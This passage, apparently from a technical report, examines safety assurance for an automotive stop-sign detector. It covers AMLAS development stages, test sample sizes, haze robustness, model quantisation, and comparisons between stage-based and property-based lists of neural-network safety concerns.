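The team chooses YOLO ("you only look once"), a widely used family of object detectors, and starts from the truck network discussed earlier. It trains many candidate models and tests them on the held-back images. From those that pass, it selects one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. Paterson and colleagues plot missed signs against false detections to find such a model. Hawkins plots mean average precision (mAP), which combines both kinds of error and so can't show the trade-off. Several candidates may be Pareto optimal, so the team still has to decide whether a missed sign or a false detection is worse for the car. Both sources recommend recording the reasons for the choice in a development log.

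When a team tests many candidate models on few images, some will pass by luck. Holding back 20% of 52,000 images leaves about 242 test images per class on average. Suppose a model's true recall is 94%, just below the required 95%. If the images are independent, the model has about a 30% chance of missing no more than 12 of the 242 and passing. A team that trains 20 such models will probably see several of them pass.

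The images aren't independent, though. If the team keeps each sign's 30 images together, 242 images show only about eight physical stop signs, which is far too few to establish a rate of 95%. For comparison, Pai calculates that the aircraft component needs at least 26,393 independent samples to keep the difference between measured and true error within 0.012, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Pai calls this bound pessimistic, and other methods need fewer samples, but any reasonable method would need more than eight signs.

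### Verification: what a haze level of 0.5 means

The verification set includes extra images at the extremes of each feature and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. Fog is a particular problem for the car's camera, so the team adds artificial haze to the images until the detector's performance falls below 0.90. Hawkins reports that this happens at a perturbation level of 0.5.

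The haze comes from a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, developed. It blends every pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

At ε = 0 the image doesn't change, and at ε = 1 it is a single solid colour. At 0.5, half of each pixel's value is haze. Paterson and colleagues argue that the detector is robust enough if 0.5 is more than the car would encounter in normal operation. To use that argument, the team has to know what level of real haze 0.5 corresponds to, and neither source gives this.

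A value of ε can be roughly converted to a visibility V, which meteorologists define as the distance over which fog removes 95% of the light in a beam. The share of a sign's light that survives over a distance d is then 0.05 raised to the power d/V, and ε is the share lost, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(d/V). For a sign at 80 metres, ε = 0.5 means a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility is 100 metres, ε for the same sign is 0.91, and it falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres away. On a wet road, with the same reaction time and braking as before, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 38 metres to stop. The test therefore supports driving in light fog but not in thick fog, though the robustness requirement includes "high" fog.

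Real fog also hides distant objects more than near ones, whereas the formula adds the same haze to the whole image. Hawkins's team uses simple mathematical models of fog to create some of its training images too. If those images resemble the hazy test images, the detector may have learned to handle the formula's haze rather than real fog.

Hawkins's curve may come from a different experiment in the *DeepCert* paper, in which case it isn't evidence about a stop-sign detector. That paper also has a "Model 3B", which classifies seven German speed-limit signs in images of 32 × 32 pixels. This model is scored on accuracy, not mAP, and doesn't have to locate signs or recognise stop signs. The AMLAS article calls its own plot illustrative, and it is safest to treat Hawkins's curve the same way.

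In the original experiments, Paterson, Wu and colleagues found that Model 3B misclassified some signs of one class at low levels of haze, although its overall accuracy held up. They also found that a model fairly robust to haze did poorly when the contrast changed. The team should therefore look beyond average accuracy to the individual signs that fail first, and repeat the test for each of the six features.

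If thick fog remains a problem, Hawkins would let the team renegotiate the requirement so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. The car must then measure the fog, and that measurement becomes a new concern.

### Deployment: a different model from the one tested

The last step appears only in the AMLAS article. Paterson and colleagues suppose the team develops its model in TensorFlow but the car's small computer needs TensorFlow Lite, a lighter version of the software. The conversion compresses the model by quantisation, so the team has to verify the model again against the three safety requirements.

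Compression can reduce accuracy enough to matter. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, compressed five sizes of a YOLO model and tested them on COCO. In one common 8-bit format, mAP fell from 0.405 to 0.333 for the smallest model and from 0.551 to 0.520 for the largest. They used different conversion software and tested on everyday objects, so the figures won't carry over exactly. But a stop-sign detector that scored 0.92 before compression and lost 0.03 would no longer meet the 0.90 target.

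Compression can also change which conditions cause problems. When the researchers added medium noise to the images, the largest model lost 27% of its score at full precision and 35% in the 8-bit format. Under blur, the compressed models often kept about the same share of their clean-image scores as the originals did. A team that retested the compressed model only on clean images could miss its added sensitivity to noise, which is likely to matter at night.

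The car may not need such strong compression. On the graphics card in these experiments, a 16-bit format lost almost no accuracy and was slightly faster than the 8-bit one for every model size. The result could differ on a car's computer, so the team should measure it there before accepting the loss of accuracy.

### Where the team should have caught each gap

Each gap can be revealed by asking the right question at a particular stage. The last column gives the justification or check that the two sources offer for that step.

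| Gap | Stage | Question | What the sources propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a few signs in every frame | Scoping | Does the 95% hold for each sign or only on average? | Work back from the permitted misses per 1,000 miles |
| A recall of 0.90 passes | Requirements | Can a detector reach the score and still break a safety requirement? | Expert review, or simulation of a system that meets the translated requirements |
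| A badly sized box passes | Requirements | How far out in metres can an accepted box be? | Calculate distances from the development images |
| Combinations have no images | Data | How many images does each viable combination have? | A report justifying the data requirements, with expert review and statistics |
| The same sign is in training and test data | Data | Do the two sets share any physical signs? | An independent verification set, made by other people |
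| A weak candidate passes by luck | Learning | How many different signs does the result rest on? | A log of choices, then tests on the verification set |
| The haze level has no meaning on the road | Verification | What visibility does 0.5 represent? | Compare it with the levels expected in normal operation |
| The compressed model is worse | Deployment | Is this the model that the team tested? | Rerun the verification on the car's hardware |

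The simulation that Paterson and colleagues propose for the requirements stage would be especially useful here, because the team can run it before gathering any data. The team could simulate a detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames and makes no false detections, compare the result with the three safety requirements, and see the failure immediately. It could then repeat the run with the misses concentrated on a few signs, and see the car drive past them.

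## Lists built from properties instead of stages

Several questions in the worked example drew on knowledge that the stages don't supply. For instance, people only ask whether the training and test images show the same physical signs if they already know that this overlap inflates test results. A property-based list records such knowledge, starting from what learned models depend on and how they tend to fail. Engineers at Bosch published one in 2020 and revised it in 2024, so readers can see what the first version missed.

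### How the first list came about

Willers and colleagues began with the fact that supervised learning only approximates the true relation between images and labels, so the network gives wrong outputs where the approximation is poor. Some of their nine concerns are reasons for a poor approximation, and others are black-box traits, which make weaknesses hard to find.

The formula for training helps to explain the list. Given n labelled images, training looks for a model h with a small average loss:

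R(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), for i from 1 to n.

Here ℓ is the loss on one image. Willers and colleagues didn't go through the formula symbol by symbol, but all nine of their concerns relate to some part of it:

- The images xᵢ may not represent the real world, may include hardly any rare critical situations, and may be too similar to the test images.
- The labels yᵢ may be wrong.
- The factor 1/n gives every image the same weight, as the usual test metrics do, although some mistakes are far more dangerous than others.
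- The model h may be brittle or report unreliable confidence, and people can't follow how it reaches its outputs.
- The whole average describes the world at the time of data collection, and the world changes.

An average that weights every error equally can hide a serious problem. Suppose a test set has 990 parking signs and 10 stop signs, and the detector finds every parking sign but no stop signs. Its average error is 1%. If a missed stop sign counts 100 times as much as a missed parking sign, the weighted error is 1,000/1,990, or about 50%. Abrecht and colleagues explain that safety engineers typically treat risk as exposure times severity. The plain average reflects how often something happens, but engineers have to add severity through weights or extra images of the dangerous cases.

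### The fourteen concerns of 2024

Two of the first list's four authors also worked on the revision, which drew on discussions with safety experts. The revision has fourteen concerns in four categories. The table gives examples of them for the stop-sign detector, and its last column shows how each concern relates to the 2020 list.

| Category | Concern | Possible example | Relation to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
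| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | The ODD document mentions rain but not every way that wet glass distorts a sign | Split from a broader concern |
| Open-world context | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | No image shows a hand-held stop sign | Split from the same concern |
| Open-world context | Distributional shift over time | A new design of stop sign comes into use | Kept |
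| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | Neighbouring video frames are in both the training and test data | Kept |
| Data and data set preparation | Insufficient labelling quality | Some boxes cut off the edge of the sign | Kept |
| Data and data set preparation | Susceptibility to data biases | Nearly all the stop signs are on the same side of the road | Split from the same concern |
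| Data and data set preparation | Domain mismatch | The training images come from a different camera | Split from the same concern |
| Network characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | Extra night images make the detector worse by day | New |
| Network characteristics | Uncertainty quantification challenges | A red balloon gets a high score as a stop sign | Extended |
| Network characteristics | Brittleness | The detector finds a sign in one frame and loses it in the next | Kept |
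| Network characteristics | Incomprehensibility | Nobody can tell which features of a sign the detector uses | Kept |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | The team wants the car to obey every stop sign, but the labelling rules cover only fixed ones | New |
| Analysis and evaluation | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | A missed sign 10 metres away counts the same as one 200 metres away | Extended |
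| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | No test shows how the detector handles a sign bent in a crash | Kept |

Limited specifiability and insufficient coverage call for different responses. Nobody can specify everything a camera might see, so Abrecht and colleagues suggest recording in varied real conditions, which captures details nobody thought to specify. A test track or simulator is less likely to include such details. Insufficient coverage is a gap between the collected data and the ODD, and rare events make it hard to close. The probability of increasingly rare events may fall so slowly that together they are too common to neglect.

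A data set can match the streets perfectly and still be biased in the sense meant here. Streets have fewer wheelchair users than people on foot, so a representative data set does too, and the detector may be worse at finding wheelchair users. The developers can add more images of them, but that may affect how well the detector finds everyone else.

Distributional shift over time and domain mismatch both mean that the images in use differ from those in training. A team can reduce a mismatch by collecting images with the right camera, but it can't stop a road authority from changing its signs.

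Building a model involves choices that look like routine engineering. One is the loss function. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, doesn't account for the fact that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Another is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on images designed to fool it. This can make the network worse on ordinary images or less robust to some other kinds of corruption.

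Confidence scores are unreliable partly because of how networks calculate them. Many detectors use the softmax function, which divides a total score of 1 among the classes the network knows. An object that belongs to none of these classes can therefore still get a high score if one class fits much better than the others. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that a common type of network can give arbitrarily high scores to inputs far from its training data.

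Brittleness includes sensitivity to context. In one experiment that Abrecht and colleagues mention, a network detected a person after researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey. Detections that flicker between video frames are another form of brittleness, and they cause trouble for software that tracks objects over time.

Misalignment can arise between any two of three things: what people want the system to do, what they specify, and what it does. Two networks can score equally well on the training objective and still fail in different situations, because the objective doesn't determine everything the developers care about.

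Evaluation that ignores safety can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Willers and colleagues consider a car travelling at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss hardly matters for emergency braking, but the usual metrics count it in full. Abrecht and colleagues describe a test set that overstates a detector's performance because it has too many large, unobstructed objects.

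### What the revision shows about completeness

Six of the nine original concerns stayed the same, three expanded into six, and two new ones were added. None was dropped, so the first list was incomplete but had no irrelevant entries.

Much of the growth came from splitting one entry, the concern that the data might not be a good approximation of the real world, into four. The original entry already mentioned all four problems: aspects of the world that a description may leave out, data that don't approximate the ODD well enough, over-represented factors, and differences in camera position. Listing them separately makes them easier to notice and assign.

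If those four count as present in 2020, the first list contained twelve of the fourteen concerns, or about 86%. If the broad concern counts only once, the list contained nine of eleven, or about 82%. The percentage therefore depends on how finely one divides the concerns. Both figures are upper limits on the first list's coverage, because the 2024 list may also have gaps.

Even the extended entries contain new material. Unlike the 2020 list, the 2024 entry on evaluation includes the time the network takes to produce an output on the car's hardware, since a late detection can be as bad as a wrong one.

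Feedback from engineers led to the two new concerns. Willers and colleagues had treated the training process as a black box that produces a network's parameters, so they had no entry for poor choices of loss function, architecture or training data mix, although the loss ℓ and the model h both appear in the formula. The team in the toy example at the start, which went stage by stage, did find such a concern at the learning stage, where it noted that the loss gave equal weight to missed stop signs and missed parking signs.

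Misalignment is harder to derive from the formula, which assumes that the labels and the loss express what people want. Abrecht and colleagues concede that intentions and requirements arguably belong to systems engineering, but they included misalignment because nobody programs a network's behaviour directly and the specification takes effect only through training. This seems right. The first list was clearly informed by extensive knowledge of neural networks, but its scope was too narrow to include the two omitted concerns. People who train models and people who write requirements should both review any property-based list.

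It is unclear whether the revised list is complete. In the doctoral thesis *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, Schwalbe (2022) described the 2020 list as a good starting point but more of an "experience collection", with no argument for completeness. Abrecht and colleagues call their own list comprehensive, mainly on the grounds that more experts have discussed it. That is a reason to trust it more than the first version, but another round of feedback might still add to it.

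### Scope and overlap

The 2024 list covers only perception networks that learn by supervised training, including variants that generate some of their own labels. The networks have no recurrent connections, which would carry information from one input to the next, and their outputs don't feed back into their inputs. They make detailed predictions, such as a box for each object. The list therefore covers the stop-sign detector but excludes networks that give a whole image a single label, such as a model that only names the sign in a cropped picture.

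Abrecht and colleagues also assume that the system is fixed and that people use it as intended. If the carmaker adds a radar, or somebody takes a car designed for motorways onto mountain roads, their list may no longer apply. Abrecht and colleagues say that driving systems trained end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions, raise further challenges.

Newer models may need further entries, but a proposed entry may describe a faulty output instead of a source of weakness. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), a survey of large general-purpose models for driving, calls hallucination a critical safety concern. Its examples are perceiving an obstacle that isn't there and failing to detect a real one. In ISO 21448's terms, these are output insufficiencies. A team that put "hallucination" on its list would still have to find out why the model hallucinates.

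Some of the fourteen concerns overlap, which Abrecht and colleagues don't see as a problem. A mitigation that works for the overlapping part deals with every concern involved. Methods for detecting drift, for example, may help with both kinds of distributional shift. The researchers would rather have an extra entry than merge two concerns and lose the difference between them.

This is a good policy for finding concerns, because reviewing a duplicate takes a few minutes, while missing a concern may lead to someone's death. The safety case needs more care because several concerns can depend on the same mitigation. In Willers and colleagues' table of mitigations, reliable confidence information helps with five of the nine concerns, so if the confidence scores are wrong, all five mitigations weaken at once. A team with overlapping concerns should therefore record which ones share a mitigation.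 It also shouldn't report progress as "twelve of fourteen closed", since the entries are neither independent nor equally important.

### Two lists of missing qualities

Two shorter lists take a different approach and name qualities that a network lacks. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, give five:

- Lack of generalisation: accuracy falls on data unlike the training data. A network trained in European cities does worse in Asian ones.
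- Lack of robustness: disturbances in the input, such as insects on the camera lens, reduce performance.
- Lack of explainability: nobody can say exactly which features and rules led to an output.
- Lack of plausibility: the network predicts something physically impossible, such as a pedestrian in a place no pedestrian could be, or gives a false prediction high confidence.
- Lack of efficiency: the network needs too much time, memory or computation, which may leave no room for a backup.

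They claim that these five comprehensively cover the insufficiencies of neural networks. They reason that weaknesses show up when somebody changes the input, questions the inner workings, analyses the output or considers the hardware. This is a better argument for completeness than either Bosch list has, because it is hard to think of anywhere else to look in a finished network. But it covers only the places where weaknesses appear. "Lack of generalisation", for example, would include every unfamiliar stop sign but wouldn't help anyone to think of one.

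*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020) lists four insufficiencies of deep neural networks: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. The black-box nature makes a network hard to assess, while the other three can cause errors directly. The paper leaves out efficiency because it depends on the hardware.

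Schwalbe's thesis, which reprints this paper, explains how to tell the three direct causes of error apart. The analyst starts with data on which the network does well and asks how the data must change before it fails more often:

- With a simple performance issue, changing one or a few features that people can describe is enough, such as making it rain.
- With incorrect internal logic, the failures follow a rule. If a network doesn't connect heads with people, it will miss anyone who is hidden except for their head.
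- With instability, changes that mean nothing to a person are enough, such as slight noise.

Engineers can use the scheme to decide what kind of test set to build. Its divisions leave few gaps, since the change either has a description or it doesn't. But Schwalbe and colleagues aim to cover the known insufficiencies, and the argument for simple performance issues has to go through every relevant attribute of the scene, which somebody has to list first, as with the completeness criterion in AMLAS.

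The agreement between these lists and the Bosch ones is weaker evidence than it looks. Sämann also co-wrote the list of four, as did Shervin Raafatnia, who worked on both Bosch lists. The list of four and the 2020 Bosch list came out of the same German research project on safe AI for automated driving. Anything this group overlooked could easily be missing from all four lists.

The field has not settled on any one of these lists. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, found no common taxonomy. They chose Sämann and colleagues' list of five over the safety-related properties in ISO/PAS 8800, which they considered too broad for perception in cars.

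### A missing quality and its source

Abrecht and colleagues point out that their own list contains the sources of insufficiencies, whereas Sämann and colleagues list properties that networks lack. Suppose the stop-sign detector often fails in rain. An engineer could call this a lack of generalisation, under which Sämann and colleagues mention changes in the weather, or a lack of robustness, under which they mention raindrops on the sensor. The engineer could take either name as a reason to test the detector in rain, but could not learn from it what to change.

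The problem might come from a shortage of rainy images, labellers who overlooked signs in them, or simulated rain that doesn't look like real rain. More data would help with the shortage, but if labellers keep overlooking signs, it will also add more wrong labels. An engineer who knows only which property the system lacks can measure the problem but may still choose the wrong remedy.

Some sources of safety concerns are faults in the evidence about a network rather than qualities the network lacks, so even a complete list of its shortcomings would omit them. For example, if near-identical images are in both the training and test data, removing the copies from the test data changes the measured score but not the network. A test metric that ignores safety is also a fault in the evidence.

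Pavlitska and colleagues show how starting from missing qualities can draw attention away from the sources of problems. The five qualities helped them find both accidents and attacks. Under efficiency, for example, they considered a slow network that makes the car brake too late, and an attacker who uses flickering lights to slow the network down. However, they left the training pipeline out of their analysis because a lack of these qualities doesn't directly affect it, even though the pipeline can cause that lack. In one of their high-risk scenarios, an attacker adds manipulated images to the training data, and they had to record this under the network's behaviour instead.

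The distinction isn't always clear, though. Brittleness on the Bosch list is almost the same as a lack of robustness, and incomprehensibility is almost the same as a lack of explainability. Abrecht and colleagues attribute incomprehensibility to a network learning its own features and having many neurons with non-linear functions. But these causes come with the technology, so a team can't remove them the way it can correct a wrong label. Sämann and colleagues separate acquired causes, which come from development, from inherited causes, which come from how the technology works, and they accept the inherited ones as given. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that vulnerability to adversarial attacks may be partly inherited, in which case better training data won't remove it. A team may be unable to fix the source of such a concern and have to limit its effects instead, for example by adding a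 second type of sensor.

### What property lists add and omit

Lists built from properties differ from stage-based lists only in degree. "Data and data set preparation" and "analysis and evaluation" closely resemble the data and verification stages of AMLAS, and one of the network characteristics concerns building the model. Sämann and colleagues tie their acquired causes to the development steps of specification, network design, training and postprocessing. Stage-based methods also include properties, such as the desired qualities that Ashmore and colleagues sort by stage.

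A property-based list gives its users knowledge about learned models that they may not have. The toy team missed the detector's high confidence on unfamiliar things. Both Bosch lists have an entry for unreliable confidence, so a team that had never heard of the problem would learn about it by reading either one. A carmaker that buys a trained model can also use such a list to ask the supplier about leakage or labelling, even if it had no part in preparing the data.

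Teams can also reuse such a list. Abrecht and colleagues derive their concerns from the application and the network's task, so the concerns apply to other projects of the same kind, whereas mitigations usually depend on the particular system. One reason to list problems separately from solutions is that they don't match one to one. Combining several sensors may help with both brittleness and uncertainty, and brittleness has several possible mitigations.

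A list of concerns can also structure a safety case. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, 2024) proposes arguing that an AI-based system is safe by systematically demonstrating the absence of such concerns, and applies the method to a driverless regional train. This gives each concern a clear place in the argument, but the argument then depends on the list being complete. Some of the fourteen Bosch concerns also cannot be shown to be absent. Nobody can fully specify an open world, for example, so a team could show only that the remaining risk is acceptable.

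A property-based list mostly leaves out the particular system and its surroundings. "Insufficient coverage" applies to every self-driving car, but few people reading it would think of the folding arm on a school bus. A team has to turn each general entry into specific questions, and to do that it needs to know the roads where the car will drive.

The list also omits some of the work done around the network. None of its fourteen entries covers converting a trained model to run on the car's computer, although quantisation can make the detector worse after it has passed its tests. The requirement to detect signs at 80 metres, which is too short for braking on a wet road, could count as misalignment between intention and specification. But Abrecht and colleagues write mainly about intentions that data and training fail to capture, so a reader might never think of braking distances.

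Abrecht and colleagues assume that people use the system as intended, so their list does not cover what keeps the car within its ODD.

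## Checking a stage-based list against a property-based list

The fourteen Bosch concerns include overconfidence but not the compression of a trained model. AMLAS covers compression at deployment, but none of its claims is about overconfidence. A team that has both can check each against the other:

1. For each concern on the property-based list, record the stages where it can arise, where somebody could detect it and where somebody could reduce it.
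2. Name the AMLAS claim that the concern could make false.
3. For each AMLAS claim, assumption and justification, think of a way it could be false, and search the full text of the property-based list for that problem.
4. If a problem has no match, add it to the list or record who deals with it instead.

Nearly any concern fits one of the six stages, because together they cover all of development. Identifying a claim that the concern threatens is a stricter test, because a finished safety case could omit a concern that threatens none.

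### From the fourteen concerns to AMLAS

The table uses the 2025 AMLAS patterns. The placements are judgements based on the AMLAS activities and on how Abrecht and colleagues describe each concern, so another team might place a few concerns differently.

| Concern | Arises | Can be detected | Can be reduced | AMLAS claim at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited specifiability of the ODD | Scoping | Data, deployment | Scoping, data | None |
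| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Data | Data, verification, deployment | Scoping, data | The data are complete (G3.5) |
| Distributional shift over time | Deployment | Deployment | Requirements, data, deployment | The team manages broken assumptions (G6.4) |
| Leakage | Data, learning | Data, verification | Data, verification | Verification is independent (G5.2) |
| Insufficient labelling quality | Data | Data, learning | Data | The data are accurate (G3.6) |
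| Data biases | Data | Data, verification | Data, learning | The data are balanced (G3.7) |
| Domain mismatch | Data, deployment | Data, verification, deployment | Data, deployment | The data are relevant (G3.4) |
| Idiosyncrasies of model building | Learning | Learning, verification | Learning | The development approach is sufficient (G4.3) |
| Uncertainty quantification | Learning | Verification, deployment | Learning, deployment | None |
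| Brittleness | Learning | Learning, verification | Data, learning, deployment | The model meets its robustness requirements (G2.5) |
| Incomprehensibility | Learning | Learning | Learning, verification | None |
| Misalignment | Requirements, data, learning | Requirements, verification, deployment | Requirements, data, learning | The translated requirements are valid (G2.3) |
| Safety-agnostic evaluation | Requirements, data | Requirements, verification | Requirements, data | The translated requirements are valid (G2.3) |
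| Rare cases | Data | Verification, deployment | Data, deployment | The test data are sufficient (G5.9) |

None of the fourteen concerns arises at verification, but verification can reveal ten of them. Even the two concerns about evaluation arise earlier, because AMLAS teams choose their metrics at the requirements stage and build the verification set at the data stage. A table with a single "stage" column would therefore give the verification team either no concerns or ten, depending on whether the column showed where concerns arise or where they can be revealed.

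Three concerns have a stage but no claim. The ODD description is context in the AMLAS argument, so it is taken as given. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a team may need a separate argument that such context is good enough, but they leave these arguments out of the pattern for clarity. A team that worries about the limits of its ODD description should write such an argument.

No claim covers the reliability of confidence scores because performance and robustness are the only types of model requirement that are mandatory in AMLAS. The 2021 pattern allows other types, so a team can add its own requirement, for example that at least 85% of detections with a score near 0.9 are correct. Incomprehensibility, the third concern without a claim, is harder to address.

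### Four concerns that are hard to place

**Incomprehensibility** arises as soon as the team chooses a deep network, and nobody needs a test to detect it. According to Hawkins and colleagues, developers should treat interpretability as a safety requirement only if they can link it to a safety outcome. Incomprehensibility has such a link because it hides other concerns. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, it reduces evaluation mostly to statistical tests of a black box.

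How far a team can reduce a model's opacity depends on the task. Hawkins and colleagues mention decision trees, which let clinicians follow a prognosis based on a few measurements, but a tree is little use for camera images. They also describe a system for diagnosing retinal disease that produces a map of the scan before it makes a diagnosis. The verification team can show clinicians the map without the diagnosis to test whether they can interpret it.

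**Distributional shift over time** includes changes that a team can foresee and changes that it can't. Abrecht and colleagues mention the seasons and the arrival of electric scooters. A team that recorded all its images between April and August can see at the data stage that winter is missing. But if it collected them before electric scooters existed, only monitoring would have revealed the problem. It makes sense to split this row in two, so that foreseeable gaps like the missing winter images are caught at the data stage instead of being left to monitoring.

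**Misalignment** can arise wherever people turn what they want into something a model can learn from. Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph. If the requirement asks only for 95% accuracy on speed signs, a detector that misreads 5% of 40 mph signs as 70 mph passes, and so does one that misreads 5% of them as 30 mph. The mistake is in the requirement, but the verification team would probably notice it first, when it looked at which signs the detector confuses.

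Now suppose the requirement sets a stricter limit on readings that are too high, but the loss function still treats all errors alike. This time the requirement is right, and the mismatch arises at the learning stage. If the row for misalignment has only one owner, that person probably can't correct both a faulty requirement and a faulty loss function.

**Rare cases** may not appear in the data at all. If a kind of stop sign appears in one of every 100,000 images, a random set of 50,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none. The team would need about 300,000 images for a 95% chance of getting even one, and one image is too few to estimate how often the detector fails on such signs. This gap arises at the data stage, but the team usually can't find it there unless somebody already knows what to look for.

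Abrecht and colleagues add that not every rare case is difficult, and that some cases are too hard for any single type of sensor, such as a pedestrian who is almost entirely hidden. More images won't help much with these. A second sensor or a lower speed may help, but those are decisions for the people who design the whole car.

### From AMLAS back to the list

For the other direction, the next table compares seven problems that AMLAS should reveal with the full text of the fourteen concerns, not just their titles, because some of the relevant material is in the explanations.

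| AMLAS element | How it could fail | Closest text in the list | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component has the right safety requirements (A1.1) | The detector's requirement is weak because a driver is there to catch misses, but drivers come to rely on the detector | Misalignment covers wrong specifications, but no entry mentions a supervising driver | Partial |
| The development process is appropriate (G4.7) | The training software has a fault | Model building covers the choice of data, loss and architecture, in an otherwise fault-free system | None |
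| Verification is independent (G5.2) | Developers learn about the test set from repeated results | Leakage describes exactly this | Full |
| The formal properties express the requirement (J5.2) | Somebody encodes the wrong outcome | The introduction to the evaluation concerns asks whether a measurement captures what it is meant to | Partial |
| Changes of software do no harm (G6.2) | A new version of a library behaves differently | Domain mismatch covers changes in how software processes images | Partial |
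| Changes of software do no harm (G6.2) | Compression makes the model less accurate | Evaluation covers the model's speed on the car's hardware, but not lost accuracy | Partial |
| The team manages broken assumptions (G6.4) | The car notices that it is dark, but the driver can't take over in time | Monitoring appears only as a mitigation | None |

The changed library shows why the full text matters. Paterson and colleagues require evidence that a newer version of a library is compatible with the old one. If the library resizes camera images and the new version does so slightly differently, the model receives images unlike those in its training data, which Abrecht and colleagues would call domain mismatch. If the library instead runs the network and the new version rounds numbers differently, none of the fourteen entries fits. A team that read only the titles would probably find no match in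 either case.

Imrie and colleagues published a formal property that does not match its requirement. They require their delivery vehicle to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions. They use code 2 for a collision and code 3 for arrival at the goal, but write the property for reaching the goal with a 2. Read literally, the property requires the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. Their reported results fit the intended property, so this is probably a misprint. In a real safety case, a reviewer would have to catch such an error by comparing the property with the requirement.

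A missing match doesn't always mean that the property-based list is faulty. Abrecht and colleagues deliberately separate problems from solutions, so their list excludes a monitor that fails or a driver who can't respond to it. It also excludes faults in training software, because it covers only functional insufficiencies. Somebody still has to deal with these problems, and the team should record who. Neither reason explains why the list omits accuracy lost through compression or through a library that runs the network. That loss deserves a fifteenth entry, covering any change to the model or its platform after testing.

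### Stage tags as a filter

Schnitzer and colleagues combine stages and properties differently in *AI Hazard Management*. They collected 24 hazards from the literature on safety, security, ethics and other fields, then tagged each with the lifecycle stages where it applies. Eight of the hazards have more than one tag, for a total of 40 tags.

| Stage | Hazards with this tag | Hazards with only this tag |
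|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 7 | 0 |
| Data collection and preparation | 11 | 8 |
| Modelling | 9 | 5 |
| Evaluation and deployment | 6 | 1 |
| Monitoring and maintenance | 7 | 2 |

At each stage, the team selects the hazards with that stage's tag. A group of domain experts and data scientists then removes those that don't apply to the project and records its reasons. Considering all 24 hazards at all five stages would take 120 decisions, but the tags reduce this to 40.

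Each stage here only filters an existing list of 24 hazards, so going through all five stages carefully can't reveal a new one. All seven hazards tagged with scoping also appear at a later stage, so a team that skipped scoping would still encounter them, but later, when they would be more expensive to fix. In AMLAS, by contrast, a team that skips scoping loses the requirements that all its later work depends on.

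Filtering by stage can also hide hazards. All eight hazards with several tags are procedural, such as poor documentation or an inadequate description of the ODD. Every technical hazard has exactly one tag, which is hard to believe. Data drift, for example, is tagged only for monitoring, but in their power-grid case study Schnitzer and colleagues recommend preparing during development for foreseeable changes. A team that relied on the tags wouldn't consider data drift until the system was in use.

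Schnitzer and colleagues drew up this first version of the list with one industrial application in mind and intended to extend it. For eight of the 24 hazards, they cite the 2020 Bosch list as a source. A team that finds the same concern in both lists should therefore not count this as independent confirmation.

### One row for each stage

The later *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, which Schnitzer wrote with a partly different team, turns such a list into part of a safety case. The method has four steps:

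1. Experts select the concerns that are relevant to the system, starting from published lists.
2. They break each concern down into specific goals. "Lack of robustness", for example, becomes a goal for each condition the system has to withstand.
3. For each goal, they write requirements that a reviewer can judge as met or not met.
4. The team applies measurements and mitigations until the system meets every requirement.

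The results go into a table with columns for the concern, stage, goal, requirement and measure. A concern that affects several stages gets a row for each, so an engineer who filters the table by any of those stages will still see it. This is better than tagging each concern with a single stage, but only if whoever fills in the table has thought of every stage the concern affects.

An excerpt for the track detector of a driverless train has ten rows for three concerns: five for inaccurate labels, two for problems with synthetic data and three for lack of robustness. The excerpt assigns each concern to only one stage. One of the rows for labels calls for training the same model twice, once on accurate labels and once on deliberately damaged ones, to see how much the damage matters. This requires a model to train, but the row is under data collection and preparation, so an engineer who filtered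 the table for modelling wouldn't find it.

Schnitzer uses the lifecycle to show both when a concern appears and when it is best to measure or mitigate it. These stages often differ, so a single stage column is ambiguous. Separate columns for where a concern arises, where somebody can detect it and where somebody can reduce it would solve the problem.

Schnitzer accepts that the method doesn't estimate how likely the system is to cause harm. Breaking a concern down into goals can also leave part of it out. If the goals for robustness cover rain, fog and dust, the team can achieve all of them and still have a detector that fails in low sun. To reduce this risk, the method for the train includes a search for unknown conditions that make the detector perform worse.

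### Is AMLAS too generic?

Schnitzer criticises AMLAS because it "remains generic", meaning it presumes no particular capabilities or shortcomings of AI. The criticism is largely true of the patterns. For labels, AMLAS has a claim that the data are accurate, while Schnitzer's table lists labelling guidelines, a knowledge test for labellers, manual inspection of a sample, the experiment with damaged labels and software that looks for suspicious labels. A team with little labelling experience would get much more help from the table.

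The criticism is less fair to the 2021 guidance as a whole. Hawkins and colleagues describe specific shortcomings, such as overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and poorly on new data. But these descriptions are in notes and examples, which only clarify the method and aren't binding, so a team could follow every mandatory rule without reading them.

There is a good case for keeping the claims general, because a general claim requires evidence whatever the cause of a possible failure. G6.2 covers any difference between the software that the developers assumed and the software in the car, including differences caused by compression, so nobody had to foresee each one when writing the pattern. A list of shortcomings covers only those that somebody has named.

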